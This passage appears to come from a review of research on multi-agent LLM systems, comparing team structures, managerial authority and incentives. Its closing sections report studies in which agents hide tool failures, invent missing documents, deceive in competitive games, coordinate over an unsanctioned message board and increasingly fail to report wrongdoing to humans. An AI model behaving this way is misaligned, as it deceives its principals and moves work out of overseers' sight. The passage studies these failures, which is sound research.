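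The table shows how each arrangement changed the average success rate relative to a single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Independent | Orchestrated | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web navigation | 32% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% | −6% |
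| Sequential planning | 57% | −70.0% | −50% | −42% |

In financial analysis, agents can study news, filings and operations separately and combine the results at the end, while in the Minecraft planning tasks each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall, in three turns. An orchestrated team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the crafting job was necessary, because the lookup takes no time and every agent can see the inventory. The team had no dispersed information to gather, and it used its budget on messages.

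These large effects come from using a team at all, not from the choice between an orchestrator and peers. Over all six benchmarks, the average success rate is 47.7 percent for peer-to-peer teams, 46.3 percent for orchestrated teams and 46.6 percent for single agents. The peer-to-peer teams' gain of 9.2 percent on web navigation is about three more tasks out of a hundred. Kim and colleagues attribute it to peers exploring many paths in parallel. However, with the newer Gemini 3.0 Flash, the orchestrated team did better on the same benchmark, with 48 percent against 40 percent.

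They also tested teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web navigation, where even a strong orchestrator cannot use facts that its workers fail to find. For all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers, though only by 2 to 5 percentage points.

### Errors in the record and errors in the result

Kim and colleagues see checking as the main advantage of an orchestrator. They estimated from the records of the runs how much extra work arises as mistakes spread among agents, with a single agent set at 1. This *trace-level error amplification* is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for orchestrated teams. Independent agents never compare their findings, so a mistake by any of them goes straight into the joint answer. An orchestrator reads each report before using it and can ask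 for more work.

Kim and colleagues also report *task-level* amplification, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and put it at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for orchestrated teams. The ratio could not reach even 2, because a single agent already fails on 53.4 percent of tasks. It is far below the 17-fold figure for independent agents because a failed task counts once, however many mistakes led to it, and because a run full of mistakes and wasted work can still end in the right answer.

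The types of error also differ. Single agents lost track of an earlier fact at rates of 16 to 25 percent, compared with 8.3 percent in orchestrated teams and 11.2 percent among peers. Teams also have failures that single agents don't, such as misread messages or conflicts over who does what. The rate of these failures was 1.8 percent with an orchestrator, 3.2 percent among peers and 12.4 percent in hybrids, which have the most complicated communication rules.

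It is harder to show that orchestrated teams succeed because they keep errors from spreading. In the statistical analysis, error amplification does not significantly predict success once the other measures of coordination are included. Kim and colleagues also give each arrangement a single value for each measure and use it across all benchmarks. With only five arrangements, each measure has only five values, so the data cannot separate the effect of errors from the effects of other differences between the arrangements.

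### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate and measures of coordination. On configurations not used in the fitting, it accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). An equation with only four parameters, which omits the coordination measures and the single agent's success rate, reaches an R² of 0.360, so the other 16 parameters add very little.

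Yet the full equation picks the best arrangement for 87 percent of the configurations left out, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. These figures are compatible because picking an arrangement requires only a correct ranking, which the equation can produce even if it overestimates all five arrangements equally. But the configurations left out came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the 87 percent mainly shows that the best arrangement is stable within a benchmark. When Kim and colleagues applied the equation to three newer models on web navigation, it ranked the hybrid first for all three, but another arrangement did better each time.

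They also derive a rule that a team brings little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. They call this their most robust finding and support it with a p-value of 0.004. But that p-value is for the effect of the single agent's success rate itself, and shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. The rule depends on how the effect of adding agents changes with that rate, and the p-value for that change is 0.105 once the analysis allows for results on the same benchmark being related, so it could be due to chance.

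Small samples alone can also produce such a pattern. Each software repair score is based on 20 tasks. GPT-5 nano solved 5 percent alone and 35 percent with an orchestrator, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70 percent alone and 50 percent with an orchestrator. Even if the team makes no difference, an agent whose solo score is low by chance will usually score higher in a team, and one whose solo score is high by chance will usually score lower.

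### Agents that see finished work

The peers in these experiments work at the same time and then compare notes. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested agents that take turns as well. In a pilot, eight agents worked on complex business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, under four sets of rules. An AI judge scored the solutions on a scale from 0.25 to 1:

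| Rules | What an agent knows before it contributes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | The role that the coordinator assigned to it | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | What every agent intends to do | 0.510 |
| Shared memory | The roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Dochkina's results only partly support the subtitle's claim that self-organizing agents outperform designed structures. The sequential agents chose their own roles and could sit out, and they scored 44 percent higher than agents with only a shared memory, but Dochkina fixed the order in which they acted. The coordinator beat both arrangements that had no fixed order. In a larger test with 16 agents and three stronger models, sequential teams scored 12 to 14 percent higher than coordinated ones.

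This result is weaker evidence about centralization than it seems, because Dochkina's coordinator assigns all the roles before anyone has started work, knowing only the task description. Headquarters in the two-division model and the orchestrator in Kim and colleagues' experiments both hear reports before they decide. Dochkina's workers also cannot see each other's output. The sequential agents may be ahead simply because, like the follower in the two-division model, they know more. But they take longer, since 16 agents need 16 successive steps, while a coordinator and its workers need two.

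The strength of the model matters too. Teams of eight Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 3.5 percent higher when they chose their roles freely than when their roles were fixed, while teams of the weaker GLM-5 scored 9.6 percent lower. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organizing themselves. But GLM-5 gained 12 percent from the sequential rules, under which agents also choose their roles, so seeing finished work may help even a model that chooses roles badly. All the tasks were synthetic, and AI models did all the judging. The smallest teams had four agents, so the study does not show whether a single agent would have done as well.

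### Larger teams

In Radner's tree, extra processors added little reading, because each subtotal went to one colleague. Agents that all write to each other have much more to read. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their data, and it shows the number of turns growing with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, which implies about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, each agent has little left for its own reasoning. They conclude that this limits teams to three or four agents, although in a separate test one of the weaker models did best with seven.

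Quality did not change significantly when Dochkina's teams grew from 64 to 256 agents. The tasks were simple, and teams of 64 already scored 0.96, so there was little room for improvement. In the teams of 256, about 45 percent of the agents did nothing.

A hierarchy can limit how much each agent reads. In *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026) had up to 50 simulated firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters respond to wildfires. Some managers divide up work that can be done in parallel, such as searching different areas. Others run work in phases, such as flying crews out only after a drone has found the fire. Managers of either kind can supervise other managers. Hierarchies designed by people scored 64 percent higher on average than four earlier systems, and those designed by language models scored 44 percent higher.

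In these missions, information is dispersed and goes out of date as the fire spreads. They are therefore more like Van Zandt's hierarchies, in which middle offices act on local information without waiting for the center, than like a question about a merger. But Ji and colleagues compare whole systems, so the gain may not come entirely from the hierarchy.

### Waiting for the orchestrator

Kim and colleagues measured success but not speed, which is the main benefit of parallel work in Radner's model. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, measured both. They point out that an orchestrator often waits for its workers, and that the workers cannot use each other's results until the orchestrator passes them on. In one task, four agents had to build a working games console in software. The main agent spent 73 percent of its time waiting, and the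 agents together spent 44 percent of theirs.

Their alternative has no main agent. The agents share a list of jobs and a running log. Each agent claims an unclaimed job and posts short notes on what it has found, what has failed and which files others can copy. Agents can't edit notes, so an agent that finds a mistake adds a correction. Each agent eventually submits its own complete solution, built partly from the others' files. In the console task, these agents waited 2 percent of the time and finished 5.5 times faster.

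The log works because agents post results before they are final and can see what others are doing. In a task matching telecom records, one agent shared its matching program before tuning it, so a colleague could start on the next step with real data. In another task, an agent stopped its own search after learning from a note that a colleague was already adjusting the same five settings.

Mao and colleagues removed one feature at a time from teams of two agents. The complete system was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a single agent. Two agents were about as fast as one, or slower, without early sharing, without information about what the other agent was doing, or with direct messages in place of the log. The speedup therefore depends on all of these features. Accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, so most of the gain in accuracy does not depend on any one feature.

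### Whether strong single agents still need a team

Mao and colleagues used two models released in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They compared a single agent, a main agent with subagents (the version of an orchestrated team built into the two companies' coding tools), and teams with a shared log. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task:

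| | GPT-6 Astra, terminal tasks | GPT-6 Astra, software engineering | Opus 5.5, terminal tasks | Opus 5.5, software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72%, $9.01 | 88%, $9.40 | 82%, $20.31 | 72%, $12.01 |
| Main agent with subagents | 72%, $25.80 | 90%, $24.97 | 80%, $30.88 | 50%, $19.83 |
| Two agents, shared log | 85%, $13.65 | 98%, $16.83 | 93%, $17.91 | 88%, $12.15 |
| Four agents, shared log | 82%, $23.90 | 90%, $30.87 | 89%, $29.98 | 91%, $24.49 |

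Subagents cost 1.5 to 2.9 times as much as a single agent and added at most 2 percentage points. They repeated each other's investigations, and the main agent added rounds of review. The drop to 50 percent happened partly because the software stops subagents if the main agent has waited ten minutes for them. Most of the failed runs ended with nothing submitted or ran out of time. The subagents may also have done poorly because the main agent was given only one sentence about them, which told it to use them.

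Teams of two with a shared log had success rates 10 to 17 percentage points higher than single agents. The single agents already succeeded on 72 to 88 percent of tasks, so the gain contradicts a general limit at 45 percent single-agent success. With Opus 5.5, two agents cost about as much as one, or less, so higher spending does not explain the gain. Four agents did worse than two in three of the four columns. Each agent in a team of four built less of its own solution, and a flaw in one shared file could spoil several submissions.

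The evidence covers only ten tasks per benchmark, with three runs of each. Mao and colleagues chose tasks that had taken a single agent a long time, because a single agent often finishes a short task before coordination can help. The results also vary a lot between runs. For GPT-6 Astra on terminal tasks, the standard deviation is 13 points for the team of two and 12 for the single agent, about as large as the difference between their scores.

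Results with other models are mixed. In Kim and colleagues' test on web navigation, the best team raised success from 45 to 48 percent with GPT-5.2, and from 36 to 50 percent with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results exaggerates both gains. In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) combined different models in one team and found no collaboration method that beat the strongest member working alone. On school mathematics, that member scored 90 percent, while a vote among the team scored 60 percent. They used only ten problems per benchmark.

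A team of cheap agents may also replace one expensive agent. On the same ten software engineering tasks, two agents running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 88 percent, while one solved 77 percent. A single agent running GPT-6 Astra also solved 88 percent, but it cost $9.40 per task, compared with $0.33 for the team. The team was slower, taking 22 minutes on average compared with 17 for the GPT-6 Astra agent.

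## AI agents with diverging objectives or a manager's authority

Some orchestrators can also order another agent to redo its work. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tried to isolate the effect of this power.

### The power to demand a revision

Five AI agents wrote market reports on gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. A Researcher collected the facts, an Analyst looked for patterns, a Writer drafted the report, a Critic checked it, and a Manager passed the work from one to the next. The Manager could only comment in the flat version of the team, but in the hierarchical version it could reject an agent's output and order a revision, up to twice per report. Agachan and colleagues ran both versions once for each of 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles, and had a panel of five models score the 86 reports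 from 1 to 5.

| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Utility score | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing clarity score | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Tokens used by the team | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The gaps in utility and clarity scores are both about a tenth of a point. Because the scores vary little, these gaps equal 0.42 standard deviations of the paired differences for utility (p = 0.009) and 0.34 for clarity (p = 0.030). The hierarchical teams used 51.5 percent more tokens but did not do significantly better on any measure of quality.

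The difference seems to arise during revision. The hierarchical Writer's first draft did not differ measurably from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary or the frequency of words such as "may" and "could". The second draft contained 1.95 more of these hedging words per 1,000, while the typical revision kept 88 percent of the text. The Writer thus qualified its claims more but left its analysis alone. Agachan and colleagues attribute this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to comply with whoever corrects them. In the 11 runs where the Manager never ordered a revision, the hierarchical reports scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than the flat ones.

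Team theory assumes that members can ignore unhelpful information. A Writer that treats every order as binding cannot ignore a poor one, so poor orders do damage. The Writer could also read for itself every fact the Manager had about the laptops, so the Manager's orders conveyed opinions more than information.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of authority, because the hierarchical Manager read the team's whole record after every step, while the flat team's Manager read only the latest output. Some of the hedging may also have been justified. The Critic had a tool that labeled claims as verified or unverified, and a Manager that saw those labels could reasonably ask the Writer to soften the unverified ones.

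The scores are open to doubt because the five models that judged the reports also wrote them. They may all mark down cautious prose where human readers would not. Their scores agreed only weakly, although each model rated the flat reports higher for utility. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which. They preferred the flat report in 21 of 39 choices, close to the half expected by chance. One chose it 14 times out of 20 and the other 7 times out of 19.

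### Two studies with opposite results

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, also found that flat teams do better than hierarchical ones. In the flat teams, three, five or seven agents answered a question separately, read one another's answers for a few rounds and then voted. In the hierarchical teams, a leader gave each agent its own instructions, such as to look for counterexamples, and chose the final answer, even against the majority. Flat teams scored 5.26 points higher on average over four tests, and the difference was significant on two of them. However, the published figures are inconsistent. On questions about social situations, the four models' accuracies imply an average gap of 9.5 points, but the gap given in the significance test is 0.89. All four models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

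Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, found the reverse. They compared a team of seven equals with the same agents organized like a company. Three executives planned the work, a drafter and a reviewer carried it out, sometimes with a specialist, and another officer issued the final answer. The company scored higher in seven of nine combinations of model and test. With GPT-OSS-120B, the company structure raised the score on a reading test from 31 to 63 but lowered the score on a test of reasoning about long stories from 69 to 60.

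The company also used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens than the flat team, probably because its executives could leave a question to the drafter alone, while the flat team always involved everyone. The laptop Manager's authority, by contrast, increased token use by half. Some of the company's gain on the reading test may come from formatting, because the score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and the last officer trimmed the answer to the required form. Neither study can separate the effect of authority from that of other changes.

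Agachan and colleagues try to reconcile the results by suggesting that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and does harm when the manager can only give an opinion. Their experiment does not test the first half of this rule. A program could check the laptops' specifications, but 85 of the 86 reports got all of them right, so the Manager had almost nothing to correct. The results of Muralidharan and colleagues seem to contradict the rule, because both tests on which flat teams did significantly better have answer keys.

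However, an answer key helps only the person who scores the test, not the leader who takes it. In a reading test, a reviewer can compare an answer with the passage, but a leader who receives an answer to a common-sense question can check it only by working out the answer again. The rule may therefore hold only for work that is easier to check than to do.

### Where a bias would come from

In all three studies the agents shared a goal, so none had a reason to mislead its manager. Agents can develop an own-division bias even within one organization if they have different targets. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give an invented example in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. A retailer scores one agent on keeping products in stock and another on limiting the cash tied up in unsold goods. The first agent orders three months' supply, the second delays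 the orders, and the first then marks everything as critical. When the second demands the finance director's approval for any order above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

A builder who scores agents this way also chooses how strong the bias is. If half of each agent's score comes from its own subtask and half from the joint result, agent 1 maximizes

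½π1 + ½(π1 + π2) = π1 + ½π2

An AI agent that gives its own division twice as much weight as the other has a λ of 2/3. With this λ and δ = 1, the loss in the two-division model is 0.432 whether decisions are centralized or decentralized.

The obvious remedy is to score every agent only on the joint result. Unlike managers, AI agents do not need pay to work hard, but training them raises a similar problem, because a single reward shared by nine agents reinforces the useless steps in a successful run along with the useful ones. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, note that many developers therefore train only the orchestrator or estimate each agent's contribution. They instead trained a company of agents, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists, on one shared reward. Its average score over 16 tests rose from 46 to 52 percent, so a shared reward can work for teams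 of this size.

But agents that share a reward in training may not cooperate in other settings. Zarov and colleagues had eight of their agents play a stag hunt, in which each player chooses between a small sure payoff and a larger one that is available only if at least six players choose it. During training, the share of agents who chose the larger payoff fell from 98 to 56 percent. In their written reasoning, the agents expressed doubts about what the others would do, and their use of selfish language did not increase. The agents resemble the two offices that both keep the old file format more than they resemble biased managers.

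Conflicts are likely to be sharper between agents with different owners. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that most current agents probably have no hidden agenda. They expect this to change when agents act for many people and companies and do not know one another's objectives.

### What AI agents tell a listener with other interests

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The senders' upward bias ranged from 0.01 to 0.12, with a bias of zero as a check.

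At a bias of 0.04, the most informative equilibrium has four intervals. If the truth is 0.50, the sender should reveal only that it lies between 0.18 and 0.51. The models typically announced 0.54, the truth plus their bias. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. Depending on the bias, the models' messages averaged 0.82 to 0.96 on a scale where full revelation scores 1, while the equilibrium scores 0.18 to 0.53. The averages exclude one model that often broke the required format.

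Telling the models to maximize their own payoff hardly changed what they revealed. But when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, so these four can work out the strategic answer but do not use it without a hint.

If AI managers behaved this way in the two-division model, both residual variance shares would be close to zero, as when managers can prove their reports, and it would be better for headquarters to decide at any bias above 1/2. The experiment gives this only limited support because the receiver was a statistical program and each game lasted one message, so no sender saw a listener discount its claims. A model that learned from repeated play might exaggerate more.

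Agents are much less candid about their own failures. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models 200 tasks that they could not carry out as asked. When the tool for reading a file was broken, the share of final reports that failed to mention the problem ranged from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi K2. In other tasks, some agents invented a document they could not download and saved it as if it were real. Nobody had given the agents a reason to lie. They reported to a human user, but an orchestrator that reads only final reports would face the same difficulty.

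*LH-Deception* (2025) describes a setup closer to that of a manager who reports to headquarters. A performer agent carries out a long series of tasks while a supervisor agent evaluates its progress, so the performer can gain by hiding its errors.

Competition gives agents a stronger motive to mislead. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against one another. One group of strong models scored 0.36 on a measure of deception when the rules did not mention deception and 0.62 when the rules allowed it. Yet these models won 80 percent of the time when the rules did not mention deception and only 66 percent when they allowed it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) also reports that agents in a game about shared resources deceived without permission and did so more often when permitted.

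In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), telling competing agents to act strategically had no robust effect on what they revealed. Showing them the history widened the difference in length between their private and public comments by about 15 words and made them deceive more.

No published experiment appears to have put AI agents in the two-division game itself, with two informed managers, a headquarters and a known need for coordination. Such an experiment would cost little and could be large enough to detect the predicted differences between the structures, which are often too small to detect with a few hundred students. Hasani Balyani and colleagues, for example, collected nearly 40,000 messages. The experiment could also test whether AI decision-makers misjudge the need for coordination as the Mexican students did.

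### Which assumptions carry over

The theory takes each manager's preferences as fixed. A prompt can state an AI agent's payoffs exactly, which no firm can do for its managers, but the agent may not act on them consistently. Reid and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a request can dramatically change an agent's behavior. Further training can also change it, as it did in the stag hunt, even though the payoffs stayed the same. A builder who has measured how much a team's agents exaggerate would have to measure again after replacing the model.

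The assumption of equilibrium play looks even weaker. Senders who announce the truth plus their bias are not in equilibrium, so the model's values of S, and the threshold of 17/28 that depends on them, are poor predictions for today's AI agents. The formulas for the loss at a given S are more reliable because they require only that decision-makers respond well to what they believe, although the students failed at this too.

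Cheap talk also requires that nobody can verify a report, but AI agents leave a record of what they do. Guo and colleagues define deception as a report that claims more success than this record supports, so anyone with the record can check for it. In the company that Zarov and colleagues trained, every agent could read any teammate's complete record. In the two-division model, such verification favors letting headquarters decide.

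But an orchestrator that reads every record in full repeats much of the reading it assigned to its workers. The record also proves only what an agent did. The orchestrator can use it to check whether a tool failed, but not whether the agent judged Japanese tastes correctly. Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish mathematical proofs, which a program can check, from open-ended research, which needs either a trusted agent or resource-intensive supervision.

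Headquarters in the model is impartial. A builder can tell an orchestrator to give every subtask equal weight, but the orchestrator is a language model and still makes mistakes. The laptop Manager had no stake in the outcome, yet it seems to have made the reports slightly worse. Its workers may also have failed to correct its errors. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *authority gradient* from aviation, where it describes a difference in rank or skill so large that juniors stop voicing concerns. They suggest that a sycophantic agent may be equally reluctant to challenge a mistaken request.

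Systems of AI agents differ most from the model in the center's ability to commit to a decision rule. A builder can replace the orchestrator's judgment with code that always applies the full-information formula to the agents' reports and charges them Groves payments in points. By the revelation principle, such a center can do at least as well as the agents would on their own. A prompt commits the orchestrator less firmly than code does, because a model may not follow its instructions. Charges in points influence only an agent whose objective includes its score.

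Peers can use commitments too. *GenCoord* (2026) considers two cooperating agents with private information that exchange commitments in a form the partner can execute. In one example, two equally likely tasks look the same to one agent but require different actions, so that agent can succeed at most half the time without a message from its partner. Exchanging executable commitments could reduce the advantage that a central decision-maker gets from being able to commit.

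### One place to inspect and one place to fail

The choice of structure also affects how well people can supervise the agents. An orchestrator with ten workers has ten lines of communication, while ten peers can have up to 45. A person who reads the orchestrator's messages sees every instruction and every report, and can stop the work in one place.

The same position makes the orchestrator a single point of failure. Reid and colleagues warn that if it divides the task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the error affects all the workers, who generally cannot see the whole task. Longer chains of delegation add another risk, because each agent may pass on any order that breaks no explicit rule. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a slight misunderstanding at the top can then reach the bottom without anyone questioning it.

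Peers can correct one another only if they do not all make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If they run on the same model and fail on the same questions, the vote is wrong 10 percent of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong answers look reliable. Reid and colleagues call this *monoculture collapse*. They also describe a *conformity bias*, in which agents that read one another's messages reinforce an error that none of them was sure of at first. Using different models reduces monoculture collapse but may make it harder for agents to match their decisions, as in Prat's result on hiring people who see the world the same way.

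People can inspect agents' messages in one place without a central decision-maker. A shared log, like the one in Mao and colleagues' experiments, collects the messages of peers and leaves the decisions to them. But agents may also communicate outside the channels their builders provide. Zarov and colleagues refer to a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which isolated agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none alerted a human.

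Zarov and colleagues built three tests on that incident and ran each of them 30 times at ten stages of their model's training. No agent took control from the human committee in charge or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99 percent of the agents refused to sign a false safety report. What changed was how often they told anyone outside the group:

| Test | Who reports to humans | Early in training (step 50) | Lowest level | End of training (step 200) |
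|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to take control from humans | Share of runs with a report | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Pressure to join a cyberattack | Share of runs with a report | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| False safety report | Share of engineers who report it | 68% | 36% | 53% |

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though their experiments do not isolate the cause. The agents usually still recognized the problem and considered telling someone. A supervisor who waited for reports would have received fewer and fewer, but one who read the agents' messages could have seen them discuss the problem.
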